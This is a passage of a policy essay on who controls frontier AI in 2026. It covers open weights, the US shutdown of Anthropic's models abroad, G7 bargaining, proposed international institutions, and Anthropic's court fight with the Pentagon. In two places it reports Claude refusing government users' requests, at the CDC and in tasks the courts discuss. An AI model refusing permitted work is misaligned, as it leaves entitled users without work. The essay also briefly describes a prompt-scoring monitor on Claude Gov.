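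Supporters of openness can draw some good arguments from the same report. The agency did not see attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. A ban on open weights wouldn't have stopped all the attackers, because some bought illicit access to models through resellers, and it couldn't have recalled the copies already in circulation.

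The attacks can still do harm. A forgotten password key could once stay exposed for years without anyone noticing, but an AI agent can now find it in minutes. Good practice could prevent the damage, but many organisations don't follow it, and cheap models let attackers reach far more of them. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders for the time being (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

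The reassurance may not last. On 1 December, after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. It advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, anyone could download a model with comparable abilities by about the middle of 2027. The November findings are fair evidence that society has coped with the open models released so far, but little evidence of whether it could cope with models that capable.

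### Whether copies are enough

Open weights may also spread power less than their supporters hope. A person who downloads Moonshot's Kimi had no part in choosing its training data or purpose, and depends on the company to publish the next version. Kimi K3 is too big for the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, a common machine for this work, so most people who want to run it must rent computers from a cloud company. The model's licence also has restrictions, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

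Open developers may depend on closed ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is true and the practice is widespread, some of the apparent competition is copying and would weaken if closed developers found a way to prevent distillation.

Konwinski's favourite precedent is the internet, which engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept open to anyone who wanted to build on it. This made it easier for new companies to enter the market, because they didn't need a telephone company's permission to start. But it didn't stop the winners from dominating that market. Google, Amazon and Meta built on the same open technology, and AI Now thinks they are among the companies with too much power.

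*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, June 2026) argues that a weak open model is fairly safe to publish but does little to limit the power of whoever holds the strongest model. An open model strong enough to limit that power would raise the same dangers that led the US government to restrict Mythos, and nobody has a reliable way to keep safeguards on it. Asawa and Gonzalez also doubt that private investors will pay for many such models, since it is hard to earn back billions of dollars from something anyone can copy. An open model three months behind is still a useful check on high prices and arbitrary refusals, but a much weaker one on a government or company that intends to use its lead before others catch up.

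### Sharing without full release

Asawa and Gonzalez, two computer scientists at Berkeley, want public-interest institutions that can work at the frontier without publishing everything. Trusted researchers would get secure access to a model's internals, including its weights, and could study how it works as well as what it answers. Developers already give outsiders some access, but choose who gets it, what they may study and when it ends. Under this proposal, these decisions would follow independent rules. The institutions would also train researchers who could advise legislators without working for a company the law would regulate.

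They compare the arrangement to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publicly explaining their inventions. They also note that independent scientists understood enough about nuclear weapons to challenge government policy, although the designs stayed secret. Many more people could test a model and inform others about it, while its developer would keep the power to withdraw it.

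Konwinski's proposal is more ambitious. He wants a research commons that would train models as well as study them, with its own large computers, access to the best models and enough money to hire leading researchers. He admits that it couldn't match the budgets of the biggest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas those companies overlook. The two proposals are connected, since Asawa and Gonzalez thank Konwinski for his comments on their essay.

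Both institutions need funding that doesn't give the funder control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with similar aims, and Asawa and Gonzalez attribute its later conflicts of interest to the cost of frontier research, which led it to adopt a commercial structure. They want permanent support from governments, companies and philanthropists so that the same thing doesn't happen again. Several funders would be safer than one, because a commons that relied on a single government could lose its computers after criticising that government's policy. These institutions would still need gatekeepers to decide which researchers to trust with the strongest models, but the gatekeepers wouldn't profit from keeping competitors out.

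## Countries that depend on models made elsewhere

A public research institution would be based in a particular country, like the companies and agencies that now decide about frontier models. A French hospital or an Indian bank can rely on an American model and be attacked by criminals using the same model. But French and Indian voters can't remove the US president, and their governments have no seat on Anthropic's board. France and India are in this sense third countries, which use or are affected by frontier models but host neither the leading developers nor the government that controls them.

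The argument from legitimacy does not fully extend to these countries. Even an American regulator with open hearings and independent judges would answer only to Americans, so a Canadian would have no more say in its decisions than in a company's. Supporters of AI sovereignty want their own country to be able to use AI and set rules for it without another state's permission.

### What the June shutdown did abroad

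On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. The shutdown was worldwide and came without advance notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), an analysis from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. *Explained* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026), an Indian newspaper article, puts the interruption at almost three weeks.

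American customers lost the models too. However, the security companies Dragos and Cisco could still use an earlier preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). US organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back.

Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their systems. They included power, water and healthcare providers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report. Some may have kept access to the preview version. A water company that lost access could keep the repairs it had made but couldn't use the model to check the rest of its network.

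Some customers switched to Chinese models. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This is weak evidence of a wider shift, because OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily and the Chinese ones were also cheaper. The direct harm was probably modest, because the order covered only Anthropic's two strongest models and customers could still buy from OpenAI or Google.

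The political effect was larger. Europeans had already worried that Washington could use American technology as a "kill switch". Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described the order as confirming that fear. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the order showed that Europe or Canada could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position".

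### The argument over access at Evian

Three days after the order, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a possible exemption that would give "trusted partners" abroad access to the most advanced American models. One diplomatic source told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved only companies, a foreign government would still have no right to a model for its own hospitals or security agencies.

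On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in everybody's interest because Europe and America use each other's technology and have linked financial systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He also warned that American companies could lose value if their customers learned that access could end at any moment.

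The companies' own proposals differed. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Such a coalition might give allies some influence over the rules, but the government that had just cut them off would still lead it. All three companies sell abroad, so they also had a commercial reason to want the dispute settled.

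No binding commitment followed. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and cyber experts to share more information. The statement contains no promise of access for anyone. In a passage mainly about energy, the leaders call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but they don't apply this to AI. They were still working on the trusted partners scheme that day, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

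The allies regained access to the models on 1 July, after the US government relented, but they still had no right to it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis in an Indian technology policy newsletter, Reddy (2026) expects access to remain uncertain. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government. Since officials help choose who gets a model early, a foreign company may have to wait while its American competitor uses it. Reddy thinks US policy has moved from protecting the public from AI to using AI to strengthen the country.

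### What these countries can bargain with

A large market gives some leverage over developers. The EU can fine a developer or restrict its model under the AI Act, and no leading company wants to lose European customers. Smaller markets have less leverage individually. India, with more than a billion people, accounted for only 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025. Market power works better for imposing safeguards than for securing access, because threatening to ban a model puts little pressure on a foreign government that is already withholding it.

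Control of essential supplies is more promising. Frontier developers need chips that only a few companies can make, and many of those companies are in allied countries, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the process. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity for data centres.

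In principle, these countries could withhold such supplies from an American project and pool them in their own. Belfield considers this a second-best option. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence against China, and neither Britain nor France could easily replace that protection. ASML's machines also contain American components, which gives Washington leverage. An embargo would also work slowly, since existing data centres would keep running. It might influence negotiations over several years, but it couldn't restore a hospital's access to a model within a week.

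Testing institutes offer a more cooperative form of influence. Britain's AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release, which gives the developer useful findings and the British government early information. But it depends on the developer's invitation, and it can't require the US government to keep a model available. Most countries have neither a strong institute nor an essential factory, so they would have to bargain as a group.

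### Buying access, building models and downloading them

A treaty could guarantee access. It might list the grounds on which the United States could suspend a model, require 30 days' notice and let hospitals keep using it while an arbitrator heard the dispute. The developer would still decide what to train. But trade agreements usually let a government restrict exports to protect its own security, the reason Washington gave in June. A treaty with such an exception would still be worth having if it guaranteed notice, because many customers could switch models within a month.

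Other governments want models of their own. The European Commission had published a plan for homegrown AI before the June order, and Canada had announced one to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest companies, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". The Canadian developer Cohere has bought Germany's Aleph Alpha and wants partnerships across the G7. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bitter counts hundreds of billions of dollars in G7 programmes to reduce dependence on the United States, though some of them are for quantum computing and won't produce a language model.

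In India, the debate moved quickly from access to ownership. Two days after the order, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to use open models. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reported that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. Macron said India and France were exploring closer cooperation on AI, according to *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026).

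Building its own model wouldn't be enough to make India independent. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes the country's reliance on foreign computing power, software frameworks and AI platforms. Belfield estimated in 2024 that training a GPT-6-generation model would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, and that the cluster of chips to train it on would cost ten times as much. A fund of $5 billion a year might pay for the training run, but it would need at least two years to buy even the cheapest such cluster. India could rent chips instead, but it would then depend on their owner.

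Running a foreign model on local machines has a similar limit. Anthropic serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, which keeps data in the country and shortens delays. But Anthropic and Amazon are both American, and the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so the servers' location would not have protected an Indian company from the order.

Open-weight models protect against a sudden cut-off, but the best are Chinese, so a government that moved from Claude to Kimi would depend on Moonshot, and ultimately Beijing, to allow the release of the next version. For most countries, the cheapest sensible precaution is probably to keep buying the best American models while testing an open one as a backup for essential services. The backup would keep a hospital running if access were cut off, but it wouldn't give the government any say over what the developers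 train next.

### Four institutions for sharing control

In a paper dated September 2024 that appeared online only in July 2025, Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions that would give other countries more of a say. The proposals rely on frontier training needing large data centres, which inspectors can find, and scarce chips, which governments can withhold.

The first institution is national regulation. Companies would submit a risk assessment before a large training run, then improve their security, report how they use their data centres and let auditors in. Finally, a regulator could block a model's release. Companies might eventually need approval before training too.

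An International AI Agency would then bring the national rules together. It would follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses. Government testing institutes would begin by evaluating models and sharing their methods. Later they would agree on standards through the international AI summits and check whether companies had kept their promises. In a final phase, they would try out inspections of data centres.

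The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's standards. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner, then audit the records and add security features to the chips. In the last phase, they would refuse to sell large quantities of chips to any country that didn't meet the agency's standards.

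Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would form a joint project. After agreeing on its funding and structure, they would train a pilot model on a shared cluster and invest more if it worked. They could then absorb the remaining private and national projects by giving the joint project first claim on new chips. In the last phase, they would make agreements with adversaries, who could verify what the project was doing but not join it.

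Belfield compares this project with a private and a national one, and ranks it first on legitimacy, safety and three other measures, second on security and last on feasibility. Belfield also admits that it would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Forethought's objection to a single Western project also applies to this one, and including several governments helps only if they can influence the project's decisions.

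The plan should worry a third country for two reasons. First, one proposed chip component would stop the chip from working unless another party kept renewing its permission. This would make smuggled chips useless, but it would also let a foreign power switch off a country's hardware as well as its models. Second, the plan might miss some frontier training runs. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Belfield treats that number as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the paper's proposals.

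### Who would get a vote

Belfield considers three voting systems for the joint project: requiring every country to agree, giving each country one vote, as in the IAEA's General Conference, or giving more votes to countries that pay more, as at the International Monetary Fund. Any of these could produce deadlock or let the other countries outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

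That arrangement weakens the project's claim to legitimacy. Leaving would also be expensive for the allies, because they would have helped pay for a cluster in the United States under American guard. They might benefit more from a less prominent part of the plan than from consultation. The project could send copies of the weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which would offer the model locally. A country with its own copy would be much harder to cut off, but the weights would be easier to steal.

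Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, is an example of real shared ownership, and Forethought has suggested it as a model for AGI. Countries held shares in a common satellite network and voted in proportion to them. At the start, an American company, Comsat, had 61% of the votes, Western European countries had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5%. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5%, so the United States couldn't make them alone and the other members, with 39% between them, couldn't make them without it. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member's vote at 40%.

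Members of an Intelsat for AI would vote on each major training run, the rules for access and any withdrawal. The United States accepted such terms in the 1960s partly because it wanted a worldwide network, which needed ground stations in other countries. Today it needs its allies' chip factories, but American developers already have the models. Intelsat mostly carried telephone calls and television, which were much safer to share than a model that can find flaws in a bank's software. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, and China might do the same.

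The table shows who would decide under each arrangement. The inspectorate's row assumes that it would work like the IAEA.

| Arrangement | Training | Access | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access treaty | Developer | United States, within agreed terms | United States, on agreed grounds and notice |
| International inspectorate | National regulators; member states vote on standards | National regulators | National regulators; the inspectorate can report a breach |
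| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-exporting members can withhold chips | No vote on who uses a model | No vote, though some chips could be disabled |
| Allied project, as Belfield expects it | United States, after consulting | United States first, then partners on agreed terms | United States; partners can leave |
| Shared ownership, as in Intelsat | Weighted vote of members | Weighted vote of members | Weighted vote of members |

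Only shared ownership would give dependent countries a vote on all three decisions (training, safeguards and access), but it would also require the most from the US government. An inspectorate would be easier to join but would take a long time to set up. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments didn't agree on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

### Where diplomacy stands

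Governments are still some way from creating any of these institutions. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

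Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

Britain has a more concrete opportunity in its 2027 presidency of the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The Prime Minister's Office announced this on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes China and India, which are not in the G7, as well as the United States. That makes agreement harder, but any agreement would cover the governments of all the leading developers. None of the announced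 topics would guarantee a country continued access to a model.

Direct talks between the United States and China have produced one narrow agreement. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't limit what companies train or sell. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Third countries might welcome another place to negotiate, though this one would raise the same doubts about China as an American-led coalition would about the United States.

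### Can treaties reach the companies?

Even a treaty that every country signed might not cover the people who make the decisions. Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar in Singapore who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI, argues in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private companies make many of the most consequential choices, including what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Proposals for global governance often say what "we" should do without explaining why those who hold the power would do it.

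In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their technology laws consistent with human rights but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. Participation in existing agreements is also limited. Chesterman cites a UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

The June shutdown supports only part of this argument. It showed that one government could force a leading company to withdraw its best models within hours. Chesterman accepts that states still have this kind of power, citing American controls on chip exports. But how a government uses that power can change with an election. The Biden administration restricted exports of some model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration then declined to enforce the rule. For a dependent country, a company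 therefore makes most of the decisions, and a foreign government may or may not override them.

A treaty can constrain private companies if their home governments turn it into law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended most production of ozone-depleting chemicals because the states that joined it passed laws binding their manufacturers. AI also has few leading producers, which should make similar laws easier to enforce. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas AI developers have nothing comparable to sell in place of a frontier model. The US government would also have to restrict an industry it regards as a strategic advantage.

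Chesterman's objection is therefore strongest for training and internal use. A foreign government can quickly see that a model is no longer available, and could complain under a treaty. It has no comparable way to discover that a company has trained a dangerous model or is using one internally, unless the company or its home government lets inspectors in.

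## Whether a developer may refuse its own government

Unlike foreign governments, the US government has many ways to make an American developer comply. In early 2026 it used several of them against Anthropic, which had refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. Two federal courts have since reviewed the government's actions and reached opposite results. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Much of that account rests on sworn statements from Anthropic's side, but the government left most of them uncontested.

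### Limits written into a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a person approving the strike.

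These limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon or a defence contractor, it couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to sift through Americans' phone records, the company would probably have found out only from a leak.

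Training is a different kind of limit because it shapes what a model will do before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow written principles that the company calls a constitution. Claude might therefore refuse an official's request when nobody at Anthropic is watching. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which should reveal most unwanted refusals, though perhaps not those that appear only in rare wartime situations.

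### An ultimatum with two opposite threats

In autumn 2025, while discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy made an "all lawful uses" clause compulsory, which left Michael much less room to compromise.

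Amodei gave a separate reason for each limit. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he said AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that lawmakers hadn't foreseen, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

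In a declaration for the court, Michael recalled a more troubling demand. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander in an emergency would then have to wait for the company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Michael's example was an offer to relax that policy. But an exception that depends on a phone call gives the company a say in a particular operation, which a fixed limit does not.

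Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said plenty of other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

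Lin treated the second threat as evidence that Hegseth didn't believe the first, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. That doesn't quite follow, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence may make it more alarmed. But it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep delivering software, and nobody at the meeting suggested that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

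### Two posts and two designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would stop these companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

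The Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many other agencies cut Anthropic off within days. The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum from Michael dated 2 March and a determination from Hegseth dated 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different statute. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

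More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though it had a strong incentive to give a high estimate. Officials were still interested in its products. In April Amodei discussed the new Mythos model with the White House, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it.

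### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because one of the two statutes sends every challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while a district court could hear a challenge to the other. In the district court, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in force while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges' explanation that they were weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military supplies during a war.

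In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held first that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. The most damaging evidence was Michael's memorandum, which attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. But the Pentagon had worked under these limits for two years without calling them a security risk. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, so signing it wouldn't have removed the supposed danger.

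Lin also held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing Anthropic without hearing it first, and that the designation violated 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned of hidden back doors, but the government dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The statute also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered, although Amodei had offered an orderly switch to another supplier.

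The statute covers only certain sensitive systems, so it couldn't support a ban on all business between Anthropic and defence contractors. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, an article for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a warning to officials who make flimsy allegations of security threats.

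### The ruling in Washington

A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
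| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures reviewed | Both social media directives and the § 3252 designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under § 4713 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic deserved a hearing beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
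| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

Section 4713 belongs to a 2018 act on the security of federal technology purchases. It covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority instead gave the verbs their dictionary meanings. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and to deny is to decline to allow. What mattered was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.)

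This reading was easy to apply to the facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. But in Lin's earlier account of what seems to be the same incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, nobody tried to stop it, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection.

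Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. CCIA quotes her as saying that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain danger as well as a possible one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May she had told Anthropic's lawyer she saw no "evidence of maliciousness". She didn't need to decide the free speech question because she had concluded that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

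The statute's text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But a general word such as "manipulate" usually takes some of its meaning from the words around it, which here include "sabotage". The consequences favour Henderson's reading. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them and leave the Secretary to choose which to exclude. He would still have to find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, but judges who defer heavily on national security are unlikely to overrule him often.

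On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when he rejected the term. The majority disapproved of Hegseth's "pungent" language but thought his post was about the contract. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's passage on this point.

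The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to the criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and in it he gives both as reasons. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude over the contract term alone. It seems much less likely that the term alone would have led Hegseth to forbid the boot manufacturer to use Claude for payroll, and that ban was the one Lin's court was considering.

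Both rulings could still be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress, while passing the act, described different threats from the one the majority found. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order of March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

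### Selling, buying, punishing and compelling

Anthropic can still refuse to sell, and neither court ordered it to drop its limits. Even Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the Pentagon, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". The Pentagon can also refuse to buy. Lin's orders never required it to use Claude, and it could have let the agreement lapse without calling Anthropic a security risk.

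The courts disagree about what the Pentagon may do beyond buying from another company. After the September ruling, it can keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors do for it. An aircraft maker could still use Claude to design an airliner, but not for a Pentagon contract. Lin's ruling protects that unrelated business, as well as sales to most of the civilian agencies that had followed the President's order. As of the spring, the government hadn't issued a wider exclusion order under the 2018 act, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

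Contractors may apply the exclusion more widely than the law requires. Those with both military and civilian customers may find it simpler to use one AI supplier for everything. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. The Pentagon can therefore do much of the damage Hegseth threatened in his post without enforcing the post.

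Nobody has tested whether the government can compel a developer to comply, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order under the act if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had no unrestricted Claude to sell. The government could have answered that it already had the model and only wanted to remove two sentences from a contract.

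That answer is fairly strong, since the limits were contractual and the Pentagon wouldn't have needed any new software. It is weaker if Claude refuses the work because of its training. The government would then have to order Anthropic's engineers to build something different, and perhaps to train a model to do what they believe it can't do safely. Priority orders for steel have never raised that question. Hegseth's post did include a milder form of compulsion, stating that Anthropic "will continue" to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Since Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, this wasn't tested either.

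### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. Axios reported in May that Anthropic, unlike other model makers, had refused the "all lawful use" standard. So the Pentagon could get models from Anthropic's competitors without a contractual ban on the two disputed uses, though any legal ban would still apply.

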